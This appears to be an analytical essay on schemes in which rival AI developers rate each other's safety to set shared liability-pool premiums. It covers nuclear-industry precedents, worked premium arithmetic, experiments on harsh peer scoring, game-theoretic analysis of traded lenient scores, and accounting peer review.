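# Lenient and harsh scoring when rival AI developers rate each other's safety

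## How peer ratings would set what AI developers pay

A peer rating is a safety score that the staff of one AI developer give to another developer. It affects what developers pay once they share a liability pool, a fund that they all pay into and that covers large harms caused by any of them. In this arrangement, a developer's annual payment into the pool, called its premium, rises as its peer ratings fall. Regulators may also use the ratings, and inspect a poorly rated developer more often or delay its releases. By rating each other, rivals therefore shift costs and regulatory attention among themselves.

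The usual argument for a pool is that a large enough catastrophe would leave the company responsible unable to pay its victims, and ordinary insurers are reluctant to cover risks of that size. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover. He proposes that AI companies insure each other through a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders, with premiums that depend on each company's risk profile and level of activity. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, which is a reason for some caution about his hopes for insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that governments would have to bring such a mutual about with a carefully drawn insurance mandate. The US nuclear industry already has shared cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant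 owners pay an annual premium for $500 million of private liability insurance at each reactor site. The whole insurance pool is more than $16 billion, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

Car insurers set premiums using past claims, but catastrophes are too rare to leave much of a record. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) therefore expects insurers of AI catastrophes to model the causes of accidents and monitor the companies directly. Insurers could instead use crude measures such as company size and scale of deployment. Such premiums would still discourage excessive activity, as Trout points out, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. A safety rating would let premiums reflect how careful each developer is.

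Choosing who should do the rating is awkward because the people best able to tell whether a frontier model's safeguards work are largely those who build safeguards for other frontier models. They know which tests are easy to pass and what a rushed evaluation looks like. They can also interpret confidential material, such as internal incident reports or unreleased models, and turn it into a score without publishing any of it. Confidentiality seems a weaker reason to use them than expertise, since an outside auditor can also sign a nondisclosure agreement and has less use for what it sees. Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety evaluations on each other's models in 2025, which shows that rivals will do this sort of work, though no premium depended on the results.

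### The nuclear industry's version

The idea of tying peer review to insurance comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that the US nuclear industry founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. All US nuclear utilities belong to INPO and fund it through dues, according to talk slides by its former chief executive (Ellis, 2015, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*).

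INPO reviews every US reactor about every two years. Its review teams combine INPO staff with experts from other power companies, and some 13,000 experts had taken part by 2010, according to *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a World Nuclear News report on testimony INPO's leaders gave after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Visiting experts share what they know with the plant under review and bring better techniques back to their own companies. Jeff Place, an INPO executive vice president, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that INPO has 300 people on staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry, and that its board is made up of utility chief executives.

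INPO gives each plant a numerical grade, which factors into what the plant's owner pays to the industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that requires its members to join INPO. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the same link as a system of premium discounts that reward utilities for safe operation. Neither Ellis nor World Nuclear News puts a dollar figure on it, and money may not be the main incentive. Ellis lists tough language, numerical grades, confidentiality and industry pressure ahead of insurance rates among the things that keep utilities accountable. INPO has also acted more directly. In one case that Trout recounts from the historical literature, it brought about the dismissal of a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the NRC.

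INPO also accredits the utilities' training programmes, and Place told Gallier that this is the only part of its work directly tied to NRC regulation. Five people decide each renewal, and three must come from outside the nuclear utilities, so insiders are a minority in this decision even though the industry is known for judging itself.

The record of US nuclear reactors since 1979 looks good. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output over a year; by 2010 the figure was around 91%. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six. These numbers come from INPO's own chief, and they don't separate the effect of peer review from that of other changes by utilities and regulators after Three Mile Island. Place himself gives the utilities most of the credit.

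INPO's system is very different from one in which rivals set each other's premiums. INPO's permanent staff take part in the reviews, so a plant's grade does not depend solely on another utility's judgment. The grade is one of several considerations in the premium, and no published formula converts it into dollars. NEIL, which charges the premium, covers damage to the utilities' own property and the interruption of their business. Captive International's *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating* (2019) describes it as underwriting essentially all the property insurance of US nuclear utilities. A separate company, American Nuclear Insurers, covers liability to the public. The link between INPO's grades and NEIL's premiums is therefore a precedent for pricing by peer review, but not for a liability pool that sets its prices that way.

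The larger difference is rivalry. Ellis subtitled his talk "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?", and much of his answer concerns competition. Utilities were regional businesses that competed less than most companies do, though he adds that this was changing. They ran essentially identical technology and had no secrets or intellectual property to protect from each other. A bad grade for a plant in Illinois would not have won customers there for a utility in Georgia. The Georgia utility did have a reason to want the grade to be accurate, since NEIL can call on its members for further payments after heavy losses. According to a Business Wire release from the ratings agency AM Best, those payments can reach ten times the annual premium. An accident anywhere would also turn the public against every plant.

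A disaster at one AI developer would probably damage all of them, much as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power. But AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and Trout describes them as locked in a race in which the winner takes most of the market. A company could therefore benefit from giving a rival a low score, apart from any effect on premiums. The developers' methods are also trade secrets. INPO has recently had a mild form of this problem with companies developing new reactors, which compete on design. Place says INPO is drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some of them just so that they can talk.

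### What exists in AI as of December 2026

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for AI that would vet frontier models before release. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that Hassabis modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers with industry funding and government oversight. On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had already criticized the plan, accusing the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

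Nine days later, The Information published *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on people familiar with the matter. According to the article, the three companies plan to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch the group, whose working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) explains that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Stan adds that the body's enforcement powers remain unspecified and that her outlet has not verified The Information's report.

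*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a longer account in Chinese by 李, lists the authority's planned functions. The authority would support third-party testing before a model is deployed, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members doubt that the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the resources to keep up with frontier models, which is a reason to borrow the developers' staff. Membership is also undecided, and the planners don't expect Meta to be among the companies evaluated in the first round.

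The Standards Authority is best treated as a plan. News coverage up to 4 December 2026 contains no report of a launch, and though some aggregator sites say it has launched, they give no good evidence for this.

The voluntary White House accord is further along. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have signed it with the Trump administration, and officials met them on 3 December 2026 to set dates, CNA reported. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. An auditor hired by the company has an interest in being hired again, but it gains nothing when the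 company's costs rise.

As reported, neither the Standards Authority plan nor the accord creates a liability pool or uses rivals' scores to set premiums. The same is true of the Paris call for AI safety and security, a November 2026 pledge by ten AI companies to permit some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* calls the pledge's enforcement unclear. Nor would scores set premiums or a liability pool exist under the independent testing that California's advisers recommended that month, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A standards body that tested models with staff on loan from its members would be fairly similar to INPO, but it would still need a mutual insurer, or something like one, before a score could cost anyone money.

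### Two distortions, and what they are easily confused with

Suppose a rater has studied a rival carefully and privately believes that it deserves 6 out of 10.

**Strategic harshness** is giving a rival a lower score than the rater believes it deserves in order to gain from the rival's loss, such as a 4 when the rater believes the rival deserves more. **Reciprocal leniency** is when two or more raters give each other higher scores than they believe are deserved, each in return for the other's, such as when two rivals exchange 8s that neither believes. Both definitions require a gap between belief and score, since otherwise there is no misreport, and a specific motive, since a rater may also misreport for other reasons.

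In an honest error, the rater believes the rival deserves 4, writes 4, and is wrong, perhaps because it saw too little of the rival's work or tested the wrong thing. A courteous rater also believes the rival deserves 4 but writes 7, because it is unpleasant to mark down people one meets at conferences and may want to work for one day. It would do so even if it got nothing in return. Rater severity is how far a rater's scores lie below or above those of others for the same work, whatever the motive. A rater whose 5 means what everyone else's 6 means will take a point off friends and competitors alike, and may not know it.

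Nobody can tell from a single score why the rater gave it. A 4 raises the rated company's premium by the same amount whether it came from malice or a bad test. Patterns across many scores make the causes easier to distinguish. A severe rater should give low scores to every company it rates, while a strategically harsh one should do so mainly where it stands to gain. Reciprocal leniency should appear as pairs of companies giving each other high scores. But there are few frontier developers and few ratings, so these patterns could take years to appear.

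Different causes of inaccurate scores need different remedies. Extra raters tend to average out honest errors, and a statistical correction can adjust for a rater who always scores a point too low. Neither does much about a rater who profits from false scores and will keep giving them. Penalties might help, but if they also fell on courtesy or error, they would mostly teach raters to choose scores unlikely to be penalized.

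A borderline case arises because AI developers disagree about which safety methods work. A company that has bet on one method may sincerely think worse of a rival that chose another. By the definitions above, this is honest error, if it is an error at all, even when it benefits the company. Nuclear reviewers with essentially identical plants had less room for this kind of bias. Checking only for lies will miss it, so designers should want safeguards that don't require proving what a rater believed.

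### Six developers and $600 million

Suppose six developers share a pool that must collect $600 million a year, whatever their scores. Two of the others score each developer from 0 to 10, where 10 is safest, and the scheme averages the two scores. That makes twelve scores a year, or two from each developer if the work is spread evenly. If one rater changes a score by one point, the average moves by half a point.

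A developer's risk points are 10 minus its average score. Each pays in proportion to its risk points:

premium = $600 million × (own risk points ÷ risk points of all six)

If all six developers deserve a 6 and get it, each has 4 of the 24 risk points and pays $100 million.

If one developer does better work and earns an honest 8 while the others stay at 6, it has 2 risk points, the total falls to 22, and its premium drops to about $54.5 million. The other five are no less safe than before, but each now pays about $109.1 million, some $9 million more, because a competitor improved. If one developer instead earns an honest 3, it has 7 risk points out of 27 and pays about $155.6 million, while the others' premiums fall to about $88.9 million. Premiums depend only on relative standing, so if all six had earned an 8, each would again pay $100 million.

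The example treats all developers as the same size and leaves out regulators. A real pool would also charge for scale of deployment. It would need a minimum charge too, because the formula breaks down if everyone scores a perfect 10 and there are no risk points to divide by. The most important assumption is that the total is fixed. This is a natural choice for a fund that has to reach a certain size, and it means that the other five developers pay whatever one saves.

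## Working out when a harsh score pays

A developer that gives a rival a harsh score can gain in two ways. Its own premium may fall, because the rival pays more of the pool's total. The rival's costs also rise, which may help the rater win customers. A designer can remove the first gain by changing the premium formula, but the second comes from competition between the developers and would exist under almost any formula.

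### The saving on the rater's own premium

In the pool where all six developers deserve a 6, each pays $100 million. Suppose developer A, one of B's two raters, gives B a 2 while the other rater gives an honest 6. B's average falls to 4, so B has 6 risk points out of a new total of 26. B now pays about $138.5 million, and A, whose own score has not changed, pays about $92.3 million.

A saves $7.7 million and B loses $38.5 million. The other four developers also save $7.7 million each without doing anything. A therefore gains only a fifth of what B loses, and would gain just as much if someone else marked B down. This weakens A's incentive a little, but A still profits because writing a false score costs it nothing.

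The formula gives A no reason to stop at 2. A score of 0 would save it $11.1 million. If A instead gave a 2 to both developers it rates, it would save $14.3 million.

The saving also depends on how safe A is. If A's honest score is 8, it saves about $4.5 million by giving B a 2. If A's honest score is 3, it saves about $10.7 million by giving B the same false score, because it was already paying a larger share of the total. So the least safe developer has the strongest financial motive to mark the others down, even though the scheme is meant to reward safety.

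If all six developers gave 2s to everyone they rated, each would have 8 of 48 risk points and would again pay $100 million, but the scores would no longer show which developers were careful. A developer that went back to honest scoring on its own would lower its two rivals' risk points, which would raise its own premium to about $109.1 million.

### A share of a fixed total, or a fixed tariff

A saves money only because the pool's total is fixed. Suppose each developer instead pays a fixed tariff of $25 million for each of its own risk points. If every rater honestly gives a 6, each developer still pays $100 million. The table shows what happens to A and B under the two arrangements as A lowers its score for B and B's other rater stays at 6.

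| A's score for B | Fixed total: B pays | Fixed total: A pays | Fixed tariff: B pays | Fixed tariff: A pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $100m | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| 5 | $110.2m | $98.0m | $112.5m | $100m |
| 4 | $120m | $96m | $125m | $100m |
| 2 | $138.5m | $92.3m | $150m | $100m |
| 0 | $155.6m | $88.9m | $175m | $100m |

Under the tariff, A's premium stays at $100 million however it scores B, so the first gain is gone. But a score of 2 now costs B $50 million instead of $38.5 million, because B's extra risk points no longer increase the total used to calculate everyone's share.

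The tariff also leaves the pool with $650 million, and the first gain can return depending on how the pool uses the extra $50 million. If the developers own the pool and it pays them an equal dividend, A receives about $8.3 million, slightly more than it saved under the fixed total. Using the surplus to lower next year's tariff would have much the same effect. A designer who chooses a tariff therefore has to decide in advance where a surplus goes. An impartial rule, which keeps a developer's own premium from depending on the scores it gives, has to do the same for its dividends.

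A more basic problem with a tariff is that if everyone's score rose to 8, the pool would collect only $300 million, half of what it needs. A fixed total prevents this shortfall, so a designer might choose it even though it gives developers some incentive to score harshly.

### The gain from a rival's higher costs

Economists call the second gain "raising rivals' costs". *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) proposed it as an alternative to predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up, hoping for higher profits later. Predatory pricing requires enough cash to outlast those competitors. A firm that makes its competitors' operations more expensive can profit immediately, even if none of them leaves the market, and may spend very little. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals but costs the firm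 behind it virtually nothing, and giving a rival a low safety score costs even less.

The model has one dominant firm and many small competitors, each too small to affect the price. When the small firms' costs rise, they produce less, and some of their customers turn to the dominant firm, which can then raise its price without losing sales. Raising the small firms' costs is profitable for the dominant firm if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost does.

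The size of the price rise depends on how customers and competitors respond. Let *s* be how many more units the small firms supply when the price goes up by a dollar, and *d* how many fewer units customers buy. Then Salop and Scheffman's set-up implies

price rise = increase in rivals' marginal cost × *s* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

where marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. If *s* is 300 and *d* is 100, a $1 increase in the rivals' marginal cost lets the dominant firm charge 75 cents more. It profits as long as its own average cost has gone up by less than that. If customers would simply stop buying at any higher price, it gains nothing.

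A's false score adds nothing to A's costs, so the condition should be easy to meet if B's higher premium raises B's marginal cost. If B pays $138.5 million as a lump sum each year, serving another customer costs B no more than before, so B has no reason to raise its prices or turn customers away. If the pool instead charges B for each unit of use, at a rate that depends on B's score, every customer becomes more expensive to serve and the model applies. A real pool would charge for scale of deployment anyway, but doing so also makes marking down a rival more profitable.

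A lump sum can still help A if it drives a competitor out or keeps a new one out. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, show that this can pay even when the firm raises its own fixed costs by as much as its rival's. In a simple case of their argument, two identical firms each earn $400 million before fixed costs of $100 million, so each keeps $300 million. In a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce, one of them alone would earn $900 million before fixed costs. If the first firm can push fixed costs up to $400 million for both, the second gains nothing by staying. Once it leaves, the first keeps $500 million, even though its own fixed costs have quadrupled. For this to work, the second firm has to believe that the first will stay. It has good reason to, since a firm that planned to leave would not have raised the costs.

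A $38.5 million increase is unlikely to drive out a large AI developer, but it might matter to a small one or to a company deciding whether to build a frontier model. Hviid and Olczak's result is also an argument against the fixed tariff. Scoring everyone harshly leaves every premium at $100 million if the total is fixed, but under the tariff, 2s for everyone would double all six premiums to $200 million. A rich developer might find that worth paying to drive out a poorer one. A single rater can't cause this with two scores a year, but a developer with influence over how strictly everyone scores might.

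Frontier AI has several large developers, unlike the market in Salop and Scheffman's first model. Salop and Scheffman (1987) later found that the strategy does not necessarily require market power in the usual sense. But A has to share the benefit, because customers who leave B can also go to the other four developers. A therefore gains most by marking down the company whose products are closest to its own. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, would judge such legal claims by whether the victim's cost disadvantage is big enough to let the other firm raise its price. One inflated premium among six competitors might well fail that test.

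Regulators' response to a score could matter more than the premium. If a low score delays B's next model by two months, A may sign, and keep, customers who would otherwise have waited for it. Changing the premium formula doesn't reduce this gain, because the gain doesn't pass through the pool. Companies have tried to use regulators against rivals before. Hviid and Olczak cite research on American makers of brand-name drugs, which lobbied in the 1970s for rules that would disadvantage generic producers.

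### How people score their rivals in experiments

The arithmetic shows what A could gain from a harsh score but not whether raters would act on that incentive. The best evidence on whether they would comes from laboratory experiments with individuals.

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, had 160 students prepare letters and hand-address envelopes for 30 minutes, in sessions of eight. Each student then counted everyone else's finished envelopes and rated the quality of one envelope picked at random from each person's box, on a scale from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same. The researchers also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the result to count and rate all the envelopes. The carrier's counts and ratings gave them a fairly objective measure of what each person deserved, which AI safety lacks.

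Some students earned $1 for each envelope, adjusted for quality. In a second group, the most productive person in each session also won $25, and only the supervisor's assessment counted. A third group had the same prize, but the assessments of the other seven students counted as well. In this group, a student who cared only about money would do best to report that all seven rivals had produced nothing.

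Students in the third group credited each other with an average of 7.6 quality-adjusted envelopes, about a fifth less than the letter carrier's figure of 9.6. Students in the second group gained nothing by marking others down but still took off almost one envelope, though this result is only marginally significant. Students with no prize to compete for were, if anything, slightly generous. Competition alone may therefore make people somewhat harsh, and raters may not notice the effect.

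Few students marked their rivals down as far as their own interests suggested. In the third group, students reported a rival's output as zero in nine of roughly 280 reports. They undercounted mainly rivals who had produced more than they had, and reported a lead of four envelopes as about three. They were more willing to mark down quality, which is harder to check. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that even when a rival had produced as many envelopes as the rater, the rater's quality mark was about 0.19 too low on the 0-to-1 scale. The counts in such cases showed no systematic bias.

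The students also worked less when their rivals' reports counted, completing 12.3 envelopes each, compared with 14.8 when only the supervisor's assessment mattered and 13.7 when there was no prize. Only 60% of the students whose rivals' reports counted expected those rivals to report their output correctly, and once the researchers accounted for this expectation, the drop in output disappeared. Carpenter and colleagues (2010) later published the study in the American Economic Review and again concluded that tournaments increase effort only when there are no office politics.

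Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, studied work for which there is no agreed measure of quality. According to Balietti's article in The Conversation, *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. In every round, each participant scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned money for the people who drew them. In one version, each displayed picture earned a fixed reward. In the other, the participants whose pictures were displayed split the reward, so each earned less when more pictures were displayed.

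The two conditions resemble a fixed tariff and a fixed total. When participants had to divide the reward, some deliberately gave low scores to pictures competing for the same exhibition as their own, and reviewers agreed with each other less. To check the scores, the researchers collected 23,627 ratings from 620 outside evaluators. Reviewers rejected more pictures under competition, but the ones they accepted were no better on average because they had also rejected more good ones. But competition made the pictures more varied and innovative. Hiding the creators' names did not prevent harsh scores, because reviewers only needed to know that a picture was a competitor's.

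### What carries over to AI developers

Both experiments support the prediction that people mark rivals down when their own reward depends on relative standing, especially rivals who are ahead or compete with them directly. They also suggest that most raters will lower scores only modestly, so a deserved 6 will probably become a 5 or a 4 much more often than a 0.

The effect on effort seems to me the more worrying result, if it carries over, and it is also the harder one to transfer.

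A developer that expects its rivals to give it a 4 whatever it does has less reason to pay for safety work that deserves an 8. *Conflict of Interest in Third-Party Reviews* describes an experiment closer to this case, in which a reviewer could profit if the assessed firm's rival succeeded. The reviewer's reports were biased, and the assessed firm underinvested. But AI developers would still have other reasons to invest in safety, such as avoiding accidents and keeping customers.

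The experiments are also a poor guide to how much harshness to expect for other reasons. The students competed for a single $25 prize, whereas the pool's premiums change gradually and A gets only a fifth of what B loses. But each student's report was one of eight, while A's score counts for half of B's average. Participants also kept their own winnings, whereas the engineers who write an AI developer's score may never notice a $7.7 million saving and may care more about their standing with engineers elsewhere. Their managers will notice it, though, and can choose who does the rating or ask to see the score before it goes out.

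### What might hold a rater back

*Peer Evaluation Tournaments* (Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert, 2024) argues that raters weigh the prize against the discomfort of being seen as cheats. In its model, raters cheat more when quality is hard to judge, because others could then mistake a false score for an honest opinion. The experiment tested this on 140 people in groups of five. Each person listed unusual uses for a piece of paper, then scored their own list and the other four from 0 to 10. The person with the highest total won about $50.

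Only eight of the 140 people gave themselves a 10 and everyone else a 0, which was the best way to win. On average, people gave themselves 7.14 and others 4.32, though some of that gap could be sincere overconfidence. The scores still carried information, since the most creative person in a group won 38% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and the least creative never won. When the researchers announced that everyone would later see an objective ranking, the best person won slightly more often, but the experiment was too small to show that this was more than luck.

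Reputation would probably stop A from giving a 2 to a developer that everyone else considers a 6, but it would do little to stop A from giving a 5. Scoring B one point lower saves A about $2 million and costs B about $10.2 million, and no one could show that the score was dishonest. A could repeat it every year. Harshness also needs no accomplice, as Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*. An investigator would therefore have no agreement to find unless a ring marks outsiders down together. The paper mentions a statistical test for this kind of reviewing, but twelve scores a year would be very little data for such a test. A strict rater may even gain a reputation for taking safety seriously.

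If customers and legislators hear that B scored 2 for safety, they may conclude that frontier AI in general is dangerous, which would hurt A too. If the six developers share that damage equally, a low score that saves A $7.7 million leaves A worse off only if it costs the industry more than about $46 million. A scandal could easily cost that much, but one disappointing score probably wouldn't, and A might present itself as the safe alternative. This reason for leniency also disappears if the scores are confidential, as INPO's grades are.

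A shared pool gives A a reason to want B to be careful, since A would help pay for a catastrophe that B caused. But A can want that and still give B a score that is too low.

B may retaliate by giving A a 2 the following year. If A has gone back to honest scoring by then, it loses $38.5 million, five times what it saved. On premiums alone, A should expect to lose if the chance of retaliation is more than one in five. If the pool picks each developer's two raters at random from the other five, B has a 40% chance of rating A next year, so it would have to retaliate more than half the time it got the opportunity for A to expect a loss. B would also have to know that A gave it the 2, which may not be hard to guess with only two raters.

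The market gain makes retaliation less effective. Suppose B's difficulties are worth another $30 million to A, and retaliation would cost A the same amount in the market on top of its higher premium. The chance of retaliation then has to exceed 55% to deter A. Under random assignment, it can't be that high in the following year, even if B is certain to retaliate whenever it can. B might be able to retaliate later, but by then A may have won the customers it wanted.

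Fear of retaliation also discourages honest criticism. Even if B deserved the 2, it may be just as angry and can punish A in the same way. If A expects this, it has a reason to give B a 6 whatever it found.

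## Working out when traded leniency pays

A rater that scores a rival leniently out of fear avoids revenge but gains nothing else. Two raters that trade high scores can both save money, because the other developers in the pool pay the difference. But they have to trust each other, since each would save slightly more by accepting the other's high score and not returning it. The trade lasts only if both expect cheating to cost them more later than it saves now.

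### A trade in a single year

In the pool where all six developers deserve a 6, each pays $100 million if everyone scores honestly. Suppose A and B rate each other, and each also has a second rater who scores honestly. If A and B give each other 10s, both of their averages rise to 8, which leaves them with 2 risk points each. The other four still have 4 each, so the total is 20. A and B each pay $60 million (2/20 of $600 million), and the other four each pay $120 million. Together, A and B save $80 million, which the other four cover by paying an extra $20 million each.

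Suppose A accepts B's 10 but honestly gives B a 6. A still has 2 risk points, B goes back to 4, and the total is 22. A pays about $54.5 million and B about $109.1 million. A saves the extra $5.5 million because B pays a bigger share of a fixed total, which is also why a harsh score saves A money.

| | B gives A a 10 | B gives A a 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A gives B a 10 | A pays $60m, B pays $60m | A pays $109.1m, B pays $54.5m |
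| A gives B a 6 | A pays $54.5m, B pays $109.1m | A pays $100m, B pays $100m |

Whichever score B gives, A pays less by giving B a 6, and the same is true for B. If they rated each other only once and cared only about that year's premium, both would score honestly and pay $100 million, although both would prefer to pay $60 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In this case the dilemma helps the public, because it makes it harder for the two developers to trade lenient scores that would mislead everyone else.

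### Why the trade can last for years

Developers in a pool would rate each other year after year, which game theorists call a repeated game, so B can punish A for cheating. Whether the punishment deters A depends on A's discount factor, the value to A today of a dollar received or saved a year from now. At an interest rate of 10%, next year's dollar is worth about 91 cents. If A also thinks there is an even chance that the arrangement will not exist next year, the value falls to about 45 cents.

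A trigger strategy is a plan to cooperate until the other side fails to, and then to punish it. In the plainest version, B gives A a 10 every year until A gives B anything less, and from then on B scores honestly for ever. A would save about $5.45 million in the year it cheated. From the following year it would pay $100 million instead of $60 million, a loss of $40 million every year. If the discount factor is *δ*, losing a dollar every year from next year onwards costs *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ and so on today, which adds up to *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*). A therefore keeps to the trade if

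$40 million × *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*) > $5.45 million

This is true whenever *δ* is above 0.12, so cheating pays only if A values next year's dollar at less than 12 cents today. If A values it at 91 cents, the future losses from cheating are worth $400 million today, while the saving is less than $6 million.

The calculation assumes that A can cheat only in the mildest way and that B's response is unforgiving. The next table changes these assumptions one at a time.

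| Assumption | A saves or gains this year | A loses later | The trade survives if next year's dollar is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scores honestly, B punishes for ever | $5.5m | $40m every year | 12 cents |
| B punishes for one year, then resumes the trade | $5.5m | $40m once | 14 cents |
| A takes B's 10 and gives B a 0 | $12m | $40m every year | 23 cents |
| B's higher costs also bring A $30m from the market that year | $35.5m | $40m every year | 47 cents |

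Rivalry between the two developers matters most. A developer that could win customers by giving its partner an unexpectedly low score has a much stronger reason to cheat, and one year's punishment may no longer deter it. If A gave B a 0 and also gained $30 million in the market, it would be $42 million better off this year and only $40 million worse off next year. Traded leniency should therefore be easiest between developers that do not compete closely, or that have a common rival among the other four. Still, every threshold in the table is low for two companies that expect to be in the same pool for a decade.

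B can punish A only if it notices the cheating. B expects an average of 8. If it gets a 6, either A broke the deal or the second rater gave B a 2. With only two raters, B will usually guess right. When it guesses wrong, it may end a deal that A was keeping, so colluding raters have a reason to prefer short punishments. They could also show each other their scores.

A known end date would also weaken the trade. In the final year, neither rater would have future leniency to lose, so both would score honestly. Because both would expect this, neither could deter harsh scoring the year before by threatening to withhold leniency later, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. A trial scheme with a fixed number of rounds might therefore produce more honest scores than the permanent scheme that followed it.

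The fixed tariff, which took away A's direct saving from a harsh score, also makes traded leniency easier to sustain. At $25 million per risk point, A pays $50 million once its average is 8, whatever score it gives B, so cheating saves it nothing on its premium. As long as the pool does not charge its members for the $100 million shortfall, the trade is sustainable at any discount factor above zero.

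Careless developers have the most to gain. Suppose B deserves a 3 and everyone else a 6. Under honest scoring, B pays $155.6 million and A pays $88.9 million. If A and B give each other 10s, B's average rises to 6.5 and A's to 8, so B pays $97.7 million and A pays $55.8 million. B saves $57.9 million and A saves $33.1 million. The other four developers now pay $111.6 million each, which is more than B pays even though B is less safe.

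### When every developer has a partner

The outsiders can protect themselves by finding partners. If C and D also exchange 10s, the four traders pay $75 million each and the remaining two pay $150 million each. Once those two trade as well, every developer has 2 of 12 risk points and pays $100 million, the same as when everyone was honest.

The same holds if the developers are not equally safe. One of each developer's two scores is now a 10, so every developer has half the risk points it deserves and its share of the total stays the same. A developer that deserves a 3, alongside five others that deserve a 6, has 3.5 of the 13.5 points and still pays $155.6 million.

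No pair can easily return to honest scoring, though. If A and B did so while the other two pairs kept trading leniency, A and B would pay $150 million each in premiums and the other four developers $75 million each. A could save about $14.3 million for one year by cheating on B, but would pay an extra $50 million every year after that. Keeping the trade is therefore better for A if it values a dollar next year at more than about 22 cents today. All six developers could go on inflating each other's scores for years without saving anything on premiums, because any pair that stopped alone would pay more.

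Trading lenient scores would save the developers money elsewhere. Suppose the regulator orders any developer with an average below 7 to make a repair that costs $50 million a year. If all six deserve a 6 but show an 8, none has to make the repair, and each saves $50 million a year. They may also face fewer inspections and shorter delays before a release. Inflating everyone's scores works better against a regulator that uses a fixed standard than against a premium formula that only compares developers.

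The industry loses knowledge of its own risk. A developer that deserves a 3 now gets a 6.5, which is higher than an average developer's honest score, so an inspector who reads only the scores would see no emergency. The pool still collects its $600 million, but if it used the scores to set the size of the fund, it would set aside too little. Nobody is harmed until a weakness that a rater saw and did not report causes an accident.

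### What happened when accountants reviewed each other

Collusion may be rare in practice even when it would in theory benefit both sides. American accounting firms have tried something close to peer rating. The profession regulated itself from the late 1970s, and by the 1990s every firm that audited public companies had its quality controls reviewed every three years by another accounting firm or a team drawn from several. Hilary and Lennox (2005) explain in *The credibility of self-regulation* that a firm could choose the firm that reviewed it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the professional body in charge, prohibited two firms from reviewing each other because it feared collusion.

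The ban seems to have prevented reciprocal pairs, since Hilary and Lennox found none in 1,001 reviews. It did not rule out a longer chain in which A favours B, B favours C and C favours A. In the pool with six developers, each member of such a chain would pay about $66.7 million. But if A stopped favouring B, B could not punish A directly and would have to persuade C to do it, so a chain should be harder to sustain than a pair. Critics of accounting's system suspected mutual favours anyway. Shortly before it dissolved, the board that oversaw the reviews described "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours" as the "prevailing cynical view".

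The best-known case is Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen. Deloitte finished it at the end of 2001, just after Enron, an energy company that Andersen audited, went bankrupt. The Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review* reports that Deloitte looked at 240 of Andersen's audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards. Deloitte had also reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems. This time, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002), it found poor documentation on some audits, as well as shortcomings in Andersen's communication with clients' audit committees and in the letters it obtained from clients' managers. These faults did not change the overall verdict, and Andersen collapsed within a year.

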